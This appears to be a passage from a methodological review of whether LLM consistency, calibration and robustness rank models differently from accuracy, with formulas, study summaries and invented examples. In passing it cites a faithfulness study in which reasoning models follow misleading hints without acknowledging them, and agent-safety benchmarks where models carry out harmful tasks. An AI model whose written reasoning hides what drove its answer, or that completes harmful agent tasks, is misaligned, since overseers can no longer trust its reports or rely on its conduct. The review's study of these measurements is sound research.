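Newer models aren't always more consistent. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) tested how consistently OpenAI's GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4o labeled distorted patterns of thinking in text. At a temperature of 0.5, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two runs, was 0.78 for GPT-4 and 0.63 for GPT-4o. At a temperature of 0.7, it was 0.73 for GPT-4 and 0.52 for GPT-4o. These results compare the models by age, not accuracy, so they don't show that the more accurate model was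 less consistent.

### Ambiguous texts

Accuracy and consistency may be correlated partly because ambiguous texts lower both. If an email is on the borderline between two labels, a classifier is more likely to mislabel it and to label it inconsistently.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compares 64 versions of each prompt, each with a different combination of six components. Labels often varied more across prompts when three human coders disagreed about a text than when they agreed, but the strength and even the direction of this pattern differed between models.

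People's judgments also vary when their instructions are reworded. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), ten paid annotators rated answers using paraphrased versions of the same instructions, and the average overlap between their ratings was 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rating answers is not quite classification, but the result suggests that perfect consistency is too high a standard for ambiguous material.

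A classifier tested on clear-cut texts will look both more accurate and more consistent than an equally good one tested on ambiguous texts. Only a comparison on the same texts can separate the quality of the classifiers from the difficulty of the texts.

### Models that are consistently wrong

Very weak models can be extremely consistent, so accuracy and consistency need not rise together. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on six sets of multiple-choice questions, with five paraphrases of nearly every question. Answering these questions is close to classification because the model chooses between four fixed options.

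Six of the models scored almost the same on all six sets, averaging 24%, which is about what guessing would give. The simplest explanation is that they chose the same option number for every question. The researchers kept the options in the same order, so rewording a question would never change such a model's answer. As models improve from this level, they start responding to the question, and their answers can begin to vary with its wording.

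Consistency may therefore fall at first as models improve, then rise once they are right on most questions. A correlation computed across weak and strong models together could hide this pattern, because the fall and the rise would partly cancel. A correlation near zero would therefore not show that consistency and accuracy are unrelated.

### The Princeton agent study

In the most detailed recent study of reliability and accuracy, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models as agents, not classifiers. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. An agent has to complete many steps, any of which can go wrong, while a classifier only has to return a label. Pan and colleagues argue that the same dimensions of reliability apply to both, but the size of an effect may be very different in classifiers.

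The agents did the 165 tasks in GAIA, which require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. They also did simulated customer service tasks from τ-bench, but only the 26 airline tasks without known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

They also tested the agents under three kinds of change:

- GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task's instructions.
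- Tools failed at random, with a probability of 20%.
- Data and tools changed format, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM".

After each task, the agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers then combined twelve measurements into scores for four dimensions:

| Dimension | How they calculated it |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Average of three scores: repeated success or failure, similarity of the steps taken, and similarity of the resources used |
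| Robustness | Average retained accuracy under the three kinds of change |
| Predictability | 1 − Brier score |
| Safety | 1 − (chance of breaking a rule × average severity) |

The overall score averages the first three rows. It rose moderately on τ-bench over 24 months of model releases and hardly at all on GAIA.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Outcome consistency, which measures whether an agent repeatedly succeeds or repeatedly fails at a task, remained low for all models. Across runs, agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they chose than in the order they performed them.

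Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and therefore vary more between runs. Part of the difference could also come from weaker agents failing at the same tasks every time. The researchers give this explanation for the agents that became more consistent on harder GAIA tasks.

Most agents were robust to tool failures and format changes. They were less robust to paraphrased instructions, particularly on GAIA, where several models' accuracy fell sharply. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy, perhaps because there are fewer ways to carry out a customer-service request.

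### Are the agent measures independent of accuracy?

The formulas for outcome consistency and predictability depend on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. Outcome consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on one task. It can't fall below (2*a* − 1)², where *a* is the agent's overall accuracy, because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average.

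The table shows this lower limit next to the predictability of an agent that always states its overall success rate as its confidence:

| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Predictability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.91 |

Both numbers are lowest at 50% accuracy, so the formulas tend to raise an agent's reliability score when its accuracy improves from 50% to 90% and lower it when its accuracy improves from 10% to 50%. A flat reliability score on a hard set of tasks could therefore be partly due to the formulas. On tasks that agents already do fairly well, the formulas would make progress in reliability look larger than it is.

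The paper's appendix describes outcome consistency as adjusted for the largest variance possible at a given accuracy. That would remove most of the problem, but the published formula divides by 0.25, the largest variance at any accuracy. An adjusted version would be:

adjusted consistency = 1 − (average of p × (1 − p)) / (a × (1 − a))

The result is 0 if every task has the same chance of success and 1 if each task either always succeeds or always fails. Apart from a small correction for the number of runs, this is Fleiss' kappa for right and wrong outcomes.

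The adjustment can completely change how two classifiers compare. In an invented example, one classifier has a 95% chance of being right on each text. The other is always right on 50% of the texts, always wrong on 30%, and right half the time on the remaining 20%, so its accuracy is 60%.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Adjusted consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes anywhere | 95% | 0.81 | 0.00 |
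| Mostly fixed mistakes | 60% | 0.80 | 0.79 |

With two possible labels, both classifiers change about 10% of their labels from one run to the next, and the unadjusted scores reflect this. The adjusted scores show that the first classifier's mistakes are completely random, while most of the second's recur on the same texts. The unadjusted score is more useful to someone who needs repeatable labels, and the adjusted score to someone who wants to know whether consistency differs from what accuracy would predict.

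The other parts of the consistency score depend less directly on accuracy. For instance, an agent can take the same steps each time whether or not it succeeds. The researchers acknowledge that theirs is only one of several ways to separate reliability from capability. Their claim that a capable agent can be unreliable is well supported, but their formulas can't show that reliability and accuracy are uncorrelated.

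### Would a capable enough model also be reliable?

In response to the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway, Rabanser and colleagues argue that measuring reliability separately is redundant only in the limit of perfect accuracy. A model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and would be perfectly calibrated if it always stated complete certainty. Current agents are far from perfect accuracy, and the team expects this to remain true because researchers keep designing harder tests.

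They add that two models with the same accuracy can fail very differently. If a model always fails on the same tasks, a developer can find those tasks and fix the problem or keep the agent away from them. The developer can't do either if the model fails on different tasks each time.

The reply is convincing for agents with moderate accuracy, but less convincing about the consistency of very accurate classifiers. The maximum possible inconsistency falls steadily as accuracy approaches 100%. At 99% accuracy, at most 2% of labels can change between two runs, so measuring consistency separately can add little. At 95%, the share can be anywhere from zero to 10%, which is still a large difference for a mail filter that handles millions of emails.

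High accuracy on the original texts doesn't make robustness tests redundant in the same way. The limit on changed labels depends on the accuracy of both runs, and accuracy on the reworded texts is unknown until it is tested. A filter that catches 99% of ordinary phishing emails could still miss most of those that an attacker has rewritten.

### Accuracy on changed texts

Several studies find that robustness rises with accuracy or general ability, but they measure robustness as accuracy on changed or difficult texts, not as the accuracy lost because of the change. Ren and colleagues correlated scores on several such tests with a general capability score across chat models. The capability score is the weighted combination of twelve knowledge and reasoning benchmarks that varies most between the models.

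| Test | What it contains | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Inference questions that fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Standard language tasks with typos, replaced words, paraphrases and other changes | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger word changes to such tasks | 45.8% |
| Original GLUE tasks | The tasks behind AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, without the changes | 61.7% |

Scores on AdvGLUE have almost the same correlation with capability as scores on the unchanged tasks. The researchers conclude that the changes do little to separate these tests from general ability. The lower correlation for AdvGLUE++ might suggest some separation, but a difference of 16 points among 26 models could be due to chance.

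The attacks also target older models. AdvGLUE uses changes that fooled BERT and RoBERTa, which are much smaller than the chat models in the study, and AdvGLUE++ targets early chat models such as Alpaca and Vicuna. Attacks designed for each new model might produce a different correlation.

ANLI can't show how much accuracy a model loses, because people wrote its questions from scratch to be difficult, so they have no easier originals. AdvGLUE alters existing questions, so one could compare each model's accuracy before and after the changes, but the published correlations don't use this comparison.

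### Accuracy that survives the change

Accuracy on changed texts depends on both the original accuracy and the share that survives, so it can follow original accuracy even when better classifiers lose more. Four invented classifiers show this:

| Original accuracy | Accuracy after rewording | Retained ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 0.95 |
| 70% | 63% | 0.90 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.88 |
| 90% | 76% | 0.84 |

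The classifiers rank in the same order by accuracy before and after rewording, so the rank correlation is 1. Ranking them by retained ratio exactly reverses that order. Depending on the measure, a researcher could report that robustness rises or falls with accuracy.

This also helps explain HELM's finding that accuracy and robustness were strongly correlated, because HELM measured robustness as a model's worst-case accuracy on changed texts. Lunardi and colleagues similarly found that paraphrasing the questions left the ranking of the 34 models fairly stable but lowered their scores significantly. A stable ranking is reassuring for someone choosing the most accurate model, but it doesn't show that the models lost little accuracy or all lost the same share.

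The retained ratio also depends partly on accuracy. With two equally common labels, guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. If rewording reduces two classifiers to guessing, one that started at 55% keeps 91% of its accuracy and one that started at 95% keeps only 53%. The weaker classifier looks more robust because its accuracy was already close to 50%. Subtracting 50 points from the accuracies before and after rewording, then dividing, fixes this by giving both classifiers a ratio of zero.

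Random variation between runs can also create a false link between accuracy and robustness. If a classifier does unusually well in its one run on the original texts, it will seem more accurate and less robust than it is, because its accuracy on the reworded texts will probably be closer to normal. Researchers can avoid this by running the original texts twice, using one run to rank the classifiers by accuracy and the other to calculate the robustness ratio.

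There is little evidence on retained accuracy in text classification. In Ganiuly and Smaiyl's phishing study, the most accurate model also had the smallest minimum drop in accuracy, but only three models were tested. The Princeton results cover more models, and the newest ones generally kept slightly more of their accuracy after paraphrasing, but these were agents rather than classifiers. Nobody appears to have published the correlation between original and retained accuracy for a large set of LLM classifiers.

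## Are calibration, consistency and robustness separate from one another?

Calibration, consistency and robustness overlap, but none can substitute for the others. Some of the overlap is arithmetic, because the formula for one property can contain another. Some comes from texts that could plausibly take either of two labels, which tend to get low confidence and unstable labels. The best evidence that the properties are separate is that problems with each need different remedies. It is less clear whether models rank differently on each property, because few studies measure more than one on the same models.

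### Honest uncertainty makes labels change

Suppose an LLM classifier gives an email a 70% probability of being phishing and picks its label at random according to that probability, as LLMs do at a temperature of 1. Two runs both return "phishing" with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both return "safe" with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. They therefore agree 58% of the time. For any probability p:

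agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If the classifier is well calibrated, 70% of such emails are phishing. Its accuracy on them is then also 58%, because the label and the truth are both "phishing" 49% of the time and both "safe" 9% of the time. So when a well-calibrated classifier samples its labels, two runs give the same label as often as one run gives the correct label.

| Probability of the likelier label | Two sampled labels agree | A sampled label is right | The likelier label is right |
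|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 58% | 58% | 70% |
| 0.90 | 82% | 82% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 98% | 99% |

The changing labels here don't mean the probabilities are bad. If the classifier still sampled its labels, it could become more consistent on these emails only by giving more extreme probabilities, which would make it overconfident.

A classifier that always returns the likelier label is perfectly consistent, whatever its calibration. If it gave these emails a probability of 99% instead of 70%, it would return the same labels on every run, but its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.29. An email with a probability of 51% also gets the same label every time, so perfect consistency doesn't show that the classifier is confident.

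### Formulas that overlap

When confidence is the share of repeated answers that agree, calibration depends directly on consistency, and making a classifier more consistent can make it worse calibrated. Suppose a classifier gives every email its usual label on 80% of runs, and the usual label is right for 80% of emails. Its confidence is 0.80 and its ECE is zero. If a developer turns off the randomness, the classifier returns the usual label every time. It is still right on 80% of emails, but its confidence is now 1, so its ECE rises to 0.20.

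The Brier score also contains a measure of consistency. Scoring confidence against single answers instead of success rates adds the variance in whether the answers are right, as Yang and colleagues showed in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*. Outcome consistency, from the agent study, depends on the same variance. With enough runs, therefore:

Brier score for single answers = Brier score for success rates + (1 − outcome consistency) / 4

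An outcome consistency of 0.36 adds 0.16 to the Brier score, even if confidence matches the success rate on every text.

Robustness affects calibration on reworded texts. If rewording lowers a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 80% while its confidence stays at 0.90, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.10. It would stay calibrated only if its confidence fell with its accuracy.

### Texts near the decision boundary

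A text is near the decision boundary if the classifier gives its two likeliest labels almost the same probability. A small push in the wrong direction then changes the label. It is easiest to see this with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which is positive when "phishing" is likelier and negative when "safe" is. In this invented example, rounding differences between two runs lower the log-odds by 0.1, and a paraphrase lowers them by 1:

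| Original probability of phishing | Log-odds | Probability on the second run | Probability after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.495 (label changes) | 0.28 (label changes) |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.46 (label changes) |
| 0.98 | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The email with the lowest confidence changes its label in both cases, and the one with the highest confidence never does.

Several studies have checked this text by text. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on seven French text-classification and multiple-choice tasks. The researchers removed apostrophes or accents, or added typos, and three people checked a sample of the edits to confirm that the correct answers still held. The researchers then sorted each model's right answers into quarters by margin, the difference in probability between the two most likely answers. In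 all six models, the quarter with the smallest margins had the highest share of answers that became wrong after the edits. The researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers instead of sampling a reply, so random sampling didn't cause these changes.

*ProSA* (2024) found the same pattern with reworded prompts on multiple-choice questions, where models were less sensitive to the prompt when they were more confident.

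The link between margin and stability was weaker in a study of medical records. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) had MedGemma 4B decide whether a patient's chart supported an instruction, using three paraphrases of the prompt. The rank correlation was only 0.204, and with at most 100 examples, the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.4. Three paraphrases also give a coarse measure of stability, which may have weakened the correlation.

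People also disagree about how to label some texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared 13 LLMs with one human coder at a time. In the more reliable datasets, average agreement was about 0.89 on texts where the other two coders agreed with each other, and 0.66 where they didn't. The LLMs also disagreed with one another much more on texts that the human coders disagreed about. This suggests that many unstable labels come from ambiguity in the text or the instructions, not from a fault in one model.

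The margin only partly explains whether a label changes when the input is reworded, because some rewordings affect the model more than others. In *PSF-Med* (2026), a test of medical models that answer questions about images, the share of changed answers differed more between types of paraphrase than between most of the models.

This shared cause links stability to confidence, which differs from calibration. Doubling all of a classifier's log-odds would make it more confident about everything and could ruin its calibration, but rewording would still change the same labels. The correlation of 0.204 is therefore evidence about confidence, although Kolbeinsson and colleagues call it a "stability-calibration correlation" at one point. They also say that models can appear well calibrated yet be fragile to paraphrases, but they publish no ECE figures to support this.

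Rewording can still damage calibration near the boundary. For predictions made with 40–50% confidence, Qwen3-14B's mean confidence was about 46% on both the original French texts and the heavily edited ones, but its accuracy fell from 50.9% on the originals to 33.6% on the edited texts. Its overall ECE hardly changed, so the problem would not be visible from that figure alone.

### What would make them separate?

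It makes sense to treat two of these properties as separate dimensions if:

- models rank in different orders on them
- they have different causes
- a remedy for one does little for the other

These tests can give different results. Among schoolchildren of different ages, ranking pupils by height would produce much the same order as ranking them by vocabulary. But height and vocabulary have different causes, and reading more increases a child's vocabulary without affecting height.

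The evidence on remedies is the clearest. Yu and colleagues tried two on the French texts. One was temperature scaling, fitted on unedited texts, and the other was a spelling checker that tried to undo the edits before the model saw the text. On the heavily edited texts, where the edits changed about 5% or 10% of the words, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy after spelling checker | ECE | ECE after spelling checker | ECE after temperature scaling |
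|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.2% | 73.1% | 5.6% | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.1% | 77.9% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 80.3% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1% | 61.7% | 24.2% | 24.3% | 5.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.7% | 74.9% | 16.8% | 17.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.0% | 78.3% | 16.6% | 16.4% | 3.1% |

Temperature scaling reduced ECE by at least 3 percentage points for every model. It changes no labels, so it cannot make a classifier more robust or more consistent. The spelling checker recovered some accuracy for every model, but less than one point, and changed ECE by at most 0.6 points. This is weaker evidence that robustness and calibration are separate, because a remedy that recovered ten points of accuracy might well change ECE too.

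Prompts can be optimized for consistency. Kolbeinsson and colleagues had an LLM repeatedly rewrite a prompt, keeping a new version only if it scored better. When the score included stability as well as accuracy, fewer labels changed across paraphrases in eight of nine combinations of model and task, but accuracy fell in seven of the nine. On the medical-chart task, the share of Llama 4 Maverick's labels that changed fell from 30.9% to 3.6%, and its accuracy fell from 63.3% to 52.7%. A prompt can have both effects by making the model give almost every text the same label. Each test used only 50 examples, and the researchers didn't report how the new prompts affected calibration.

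### Two kinds of consistency

Even consistency may be more than one property. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small LLMs rank people for scarce help, using records of households seeking housing aid in St. Louis and of emergency-department patients. A model compared two cases at a time and chose the more urgent one, rather than classifying each case separately. An algorithm then merged the choices into a ranking.

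The researchers measured coherence within a run by counting circular choices, in which a model ranks household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. Their coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the number of circular triples divided by the largest possible number. A model with no circular choices scores 1, and one that chooses at random scores about 0. They measured stability between runs with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance.

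Coherence and stability don't guarantee each other. A program that shuffles the households at random and then answers every question according to that order is perfectly coherent, but its ranking changes completely on the next run. A program that repeats the same circular choices on every run is stable but incoherent.

The models were Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason, all run at a temperature of 0.1. Each run used a random 40% of the possible pairs.

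| People ranked | Measure | DeepSeek | LLaMA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 561 young people | Coherence | 0.851 | 0.917 | 0.839 |
| 561 young people | Stability | 0.887 | 0.923 | 0.925 |
| 698 families | Coherence | 0.815 | 0.867 | 0.793 |
| 698 families | Stability | 0.885 | 0.880 | 0.930 |
| 500 emergency patients | Coherence | 0.839 | 0.900 | 0.819 |
| 500 emergency patients | Stability | 0.896 | 0.895 | 0.897 |

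Qwen had the most stable rankings and the least coherent choices in all three groups, while LLaMA was the most coherent. In a fourth group, 325 single adults, LLaMA was again the most coherent and Qwen the most stable, but DeepSeek came last on both. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that the two measures are independent in practice, and that choosing a model by only one of them means relying on incomplete and possibly misleading information.

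The reversal is clear only for families. Qwen's two rankings put 96.5% of pairs of families in the same order, compared with 94.0% for LLaMA. For young people and emergency patients, Qwen and LLaMA differ in τ by less than 0.003. That difference could easily be chance, because each value comes from a single pair of runs. The differences in coherence are more reliable, because no model's coefficient changed by more than 0.01 between runs.

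The two measures also depend on different things. In simulated rankings of 30 items, comparing more pairs made the rankings much more stable but left the coefficient at about 0.86. The researchers recommend collecting more comparisons when a model's choices are coherent but its rankings are unstable, but this won't help if the choices are incoherent.

This is good evidence that a model can be consistent in one sense but not in another. It doesn't show that consistency is separate from calibration or robustness, because Pokharel and colleagues measured neither.

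### Calibration and robustness across models

In the study by Salla and colleagues, the ten models ranked in the same order on calibration and robustness, apart from one tie. That is weak evidence about classifiers, because the tasks were question answering and some of the published scores are unreliable.

The French results show no such agreement. Across the six models, the rank correlation between ECE on the original texts and accuracy lost to heavy editing is −0.03. The correlation is also −0.03 when ECE is measured on the edited texts after temperature scaling.

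The two properties also seem to depend on different things. Within each family, larger models lost less accuracy. The smallest Qwen3 model lost 1.8 percentage points and the largest lost 0.7, while the smallest Gemma-3 model lost 1.3 and the largest lost 0.6. ECE depended more on the family. It was 3.8–6.5% for the Qwen3 models and 16.4–24.0% for the Gemma-3 models.

The difference in ECE between the families is far too large to be noise, but the ranking by robustness is uncertain because only two of the six losses in accuracy were statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so even a fairly strong relationship between calibration and robustness could have gone undetected.

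## What does it take to show that a trust ranking differs from an accuracy ranking?

Two models are enough to show that the rankings differ, if one is reliably more accurate and the other is reliably better calibrated, more consistent or more robust. Showing that the rankings are unrelated takes dozens of models, because the rankings of only a few can easily correlate strongly by chance.

### What three models can show

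There are six ways to rank three models, so two unrelated rankings match one time in six. A match is therefore weak evidence that trust follows accuracy. Nor does a mismatch show much, because two of the models may be so close that noise swapped their order.

In the phishing study by Ganiuly and Smaiyl, the models ranked in the same order on accuracy and on all three trust measures. If the trust measures were unrelated to accuracy and to one another, this would happen one time in 216. They may well be related to one another, so the chance is probably somewhere between 1 in 216 and 1 in 6. If anything, this result suggests that trust rankings follow accuracy rankings.

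Comparisons of only a few models are common. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025), a survey of benchmarks for models that write code, found that 39.5% of those from 2024 tested fewer than five models.

### Spearman rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 on average if they are unrelated. Here are five invented classifiers:

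| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy rank | ECE rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 96% | 0.04 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| G | 94% | 0.02 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| H | 91% | 0.05 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| J | 88% | 0.09 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| K | 85% | 0.07 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

With n models and no ties:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. This correlation is high but could be due to chance. Of the 120 possible orders of five models, eight give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so two unrelated rankings would agree at least this closely one time in 15.

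A single model can also change the result greatly when few models are compared. If the most accurate of five models had the worst ECE and the other four kept their order, ρ would fall from 1 to 0. With 18 models, the same change would lower it only to 0.68.

### How uncertain a rank correlation is

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how wide the uncertainty can be. The study gave 12 reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. Young used two methods to measure how often the written reasoning in these cases acknowledged the hint. One method searched for set phrases and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three LLMs. The other used a single LLM, Claude Sonnet 4, as the judge.

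The two methods ranked the 12 models with a correlation of 0.67, and the 95% interval ran from 0.16 to 0.90. This compares two ways of judging reasoning, not trust and accuracy, but the statistics are the same. The interval comes from Fisher's transformation, which has three steps:

1. Convert the correlation to z = ½ × ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)), which is 0.81 for a correlation of 0.67.
2. Add and subtract 1.96 / √(n − 3), which is 0.65 for 12 models. This gives 0.16 and 1.46.
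3. Convert both numbers back to correlations, 0.16 and 0.90.

The same correlation of 0.67 would have these approximate intervals with other numbers of models:

| Models | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.52 to 0.98 |
| 12 | 0.16 to 0.90 |
| 18 | 0.30 to 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.41 to 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.55 to 0.77 |

With three models, the formula divides by zero, so it gives no interval at all.

Even so, the two rankings in Young's data almost certainly differ, because one pair of models clearly changes places. The first method counted Qwen3.5-27B as acknowledging the hint in 98.9% of cases and OLMo-3.1-32B in 71.9%. Under the Sonnet judge, the figures were 68.3% and 81.0%. The judge's 12.7-point gap is about seven times its standard error if the cases are independent. The real error is larger because some cases share a question, but it would have to be more than three times as large to put the reversal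 in doubt.

These two models also account for most of the disagreement. The correlation among the other ten is 0.93. Publishing the scores behind a correlation lets readers see whether the rankings differ throughout or only for one or two models.

### A correlation that disappeared

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether benchmarks for the safety of AI agents rank models in the same order. One of them, R-Judge, is a classification task in which a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. In another, AgentHarm, the model acts as an agent and gets a higher safety score when it completes less of the harmful tasks it is given.

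Across 18 models, the share of safe records that a model recognised on R-Judge had almost no correlation with its safety score on AgentHarm (+0.02). Among the first seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which had suggested that models better at recognising harmless behaviour were more likely to do harm.

Seven models were too few to establish a trade-off. Two unrelated rankings of seven models have a correlation of 0.64 or stronger, positive or negative, about 14% of the time. Among random sets of seven drawn from the study's 18 models, a quarter had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, again positive or negative.

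More test items would not have solved this, because the model rankings on both benchmarks barely changed when Wang and colleagues resampled the items. The average correlation with the original ranking was at least 0.97. The result depended on which models they had tested.

The correlation of +0.02 doesn't show that the two scores are unrelated either. Its 95% interval is roughly −0.45 to +0.48, and leaving out one developer at a time gives correlations from −0.22 to +0.39. Wang and colleagues calculate that a study of 18 models has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size is at least 0.62. By the same approximation, detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes about 29 models, and detecting one of 0.3 takes about 85. If a study of ten models finds no significant correlation between trust and accuracy, that is therefore weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

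### Models of nearly equal accuracy

If several models have almost the same accuracy, their accuracy ranking is partly random, and a trust ranking will differ from it even when the two properties are closely related. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 models on 99 programming problems, running each problem five times. For 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs, they could not tell which model was really better. The task was writing code rather than classification, but a ranking of classifiers with similar accuracies would have the same problem.

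Which model ranks first can also be uncertain. In *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026), the top model came first in only 52% of resamples, and in 27% with one task left out.

Noise in either ranking pulls the correlation between them towards zero. The highest correlation that a study can expect to find is roughly:

√(correlation between two accuracy tests × correlation between two trust tests)

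Suppose the same models are tested twice, and the two accuracy rankings have a correlation of 0.8 while the two ECE rankings have a correlation of 0.6. Even if the true accuracy and ECE rankings were identical, the correlation between the measured rankings would be only about √(0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.69. Anyone who reports a correlation below 1 as evidence that trust differs from accuracy should first report how consistent each ranking is across repeated tests.

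### Models from one family

Models from the same developer often share training data and design, so they are not independent evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

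Biologists have a similar problem when they compare related species. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (2015) explains that treating related species as independent makes confidence intervals too narrow. For language models, suppose a study tests 18 models from six families of three, and scores within a family have a correlation of 0.8 on both accuracy and calibration. The study then has about as much information about the link between the two as one with eight independent models:

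18 / (1 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 7.9

One remedy is to resample whole developers instead of single models. Wang and colleagues did this with 19 models from eight developers, for a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and another safety test. The resulting interval was 0.17 to 0.97, whereas treating the models as independent would have given roughly 0.4 to 0.9.

### Measures that contain accuracy

Some trust measures follow accuracy because of how researchers calculate them, as the Brier score does. The choice of measure can also determine whether a safety score seems to follow general ability. Wang and colleagues scored the same R-Judge answers in several ways and compared the rankings with performance on MMLU, the large set of exam questions:

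| R-Judge score | Correlation with MMLU, 20 models |
|---|---|
| F1 | 0.76 |
| Balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rates on safe and unsafe records) | 0.71 |
| Share of safe records recognised | 0.16 |

A model that labelled every record safe would get a perfect score on the measure in the last row, so that measure's low correlation doesn't make it a better measure of safety. A researcher who reported only that row could still conclude that judging safety is separate from general ability. F1 has the opposite fault, since a model that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

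A trust metric's formula can make it correlate with accuracy. For example, accuracy limits how many labels can change. It helps to calculate in advance the correlation expected from the formula alone, and to compare the observed correlation with that value instead of with zero.

### A sound test

A convincing comparison of trust and accuracy rankings would follow these steps:

1. **Fix the claim and the measures.** Before seeing any results, the researchers decide whether they want to show that two models change places or that two properties are uncorrelated. They also choose the trust measures, the bins and the source of confidence.
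2. **Choose the models.** They pick models from many developers, with accuracies that are far apart compared with the noise, and publish the number of models and of families.
3. **Use the same texts.** Every model labels the same texts and the same rewordings.
4. **Repeat the runs.** Every model labels each text at least two or three times under the same settings.
5. **Resample the texts.** For each pair of models, the researchers use a paired bootstrap to find out how often the difference in each measure changes sign.
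6. **Allow for the number of pairs.** Among 18 models there are 153 pairs, so a few may seem to change places by chance. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/153, the next with 0.05/152, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large.
7. **Control for accuracy.** For calibration, they repeat the comparison with equal shares of right and wrong answers, and publish both results.
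8. **Report the overall correlation.** They give its interval after resampling whole developers, and its value after leaving out each developer in turn.

The paired bootstrap draws as many texts as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so some texts appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the differences in accuracy and ECE between the two models on that draw, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. If one model is more accurate in at least 97.5% of the draws and has the higher ECE in at least 97.5%, the random choice of texts is unlikely to explain why the two rankings disagree. When many pairs of models are compared, Holm's method makes this threshold stricter. A narrow result on calibration still needs caution because ECE is biased upward.

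Using the same draw for both models matters because they tend to misclassify the same texts, so an unusually hard draw lowers both accuracies and has less effect on the difference. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a study of models that label the meanings of words, notes that a paired test can reliably rank two models even when their separate confidence intervals overlap considerably.

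Rewordings of one text are not independent, so the computer should draw a text together with all its rewordings. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage was three times as large once he allowed for the grouping.

Repeated runs of one text are not independent either. Zhou and colleagues found that treating every run as a separate problem made intervals about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems. About 80% of their problems had the same outcome on all five runs, and even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's interval by only 14%. They recommend running each problem two or three times to measure the variation, then using the remaining runs on more problems. They used a temperature of 0.3, and repetition would probably help more at a higher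 temperature.

### How many texts it takes

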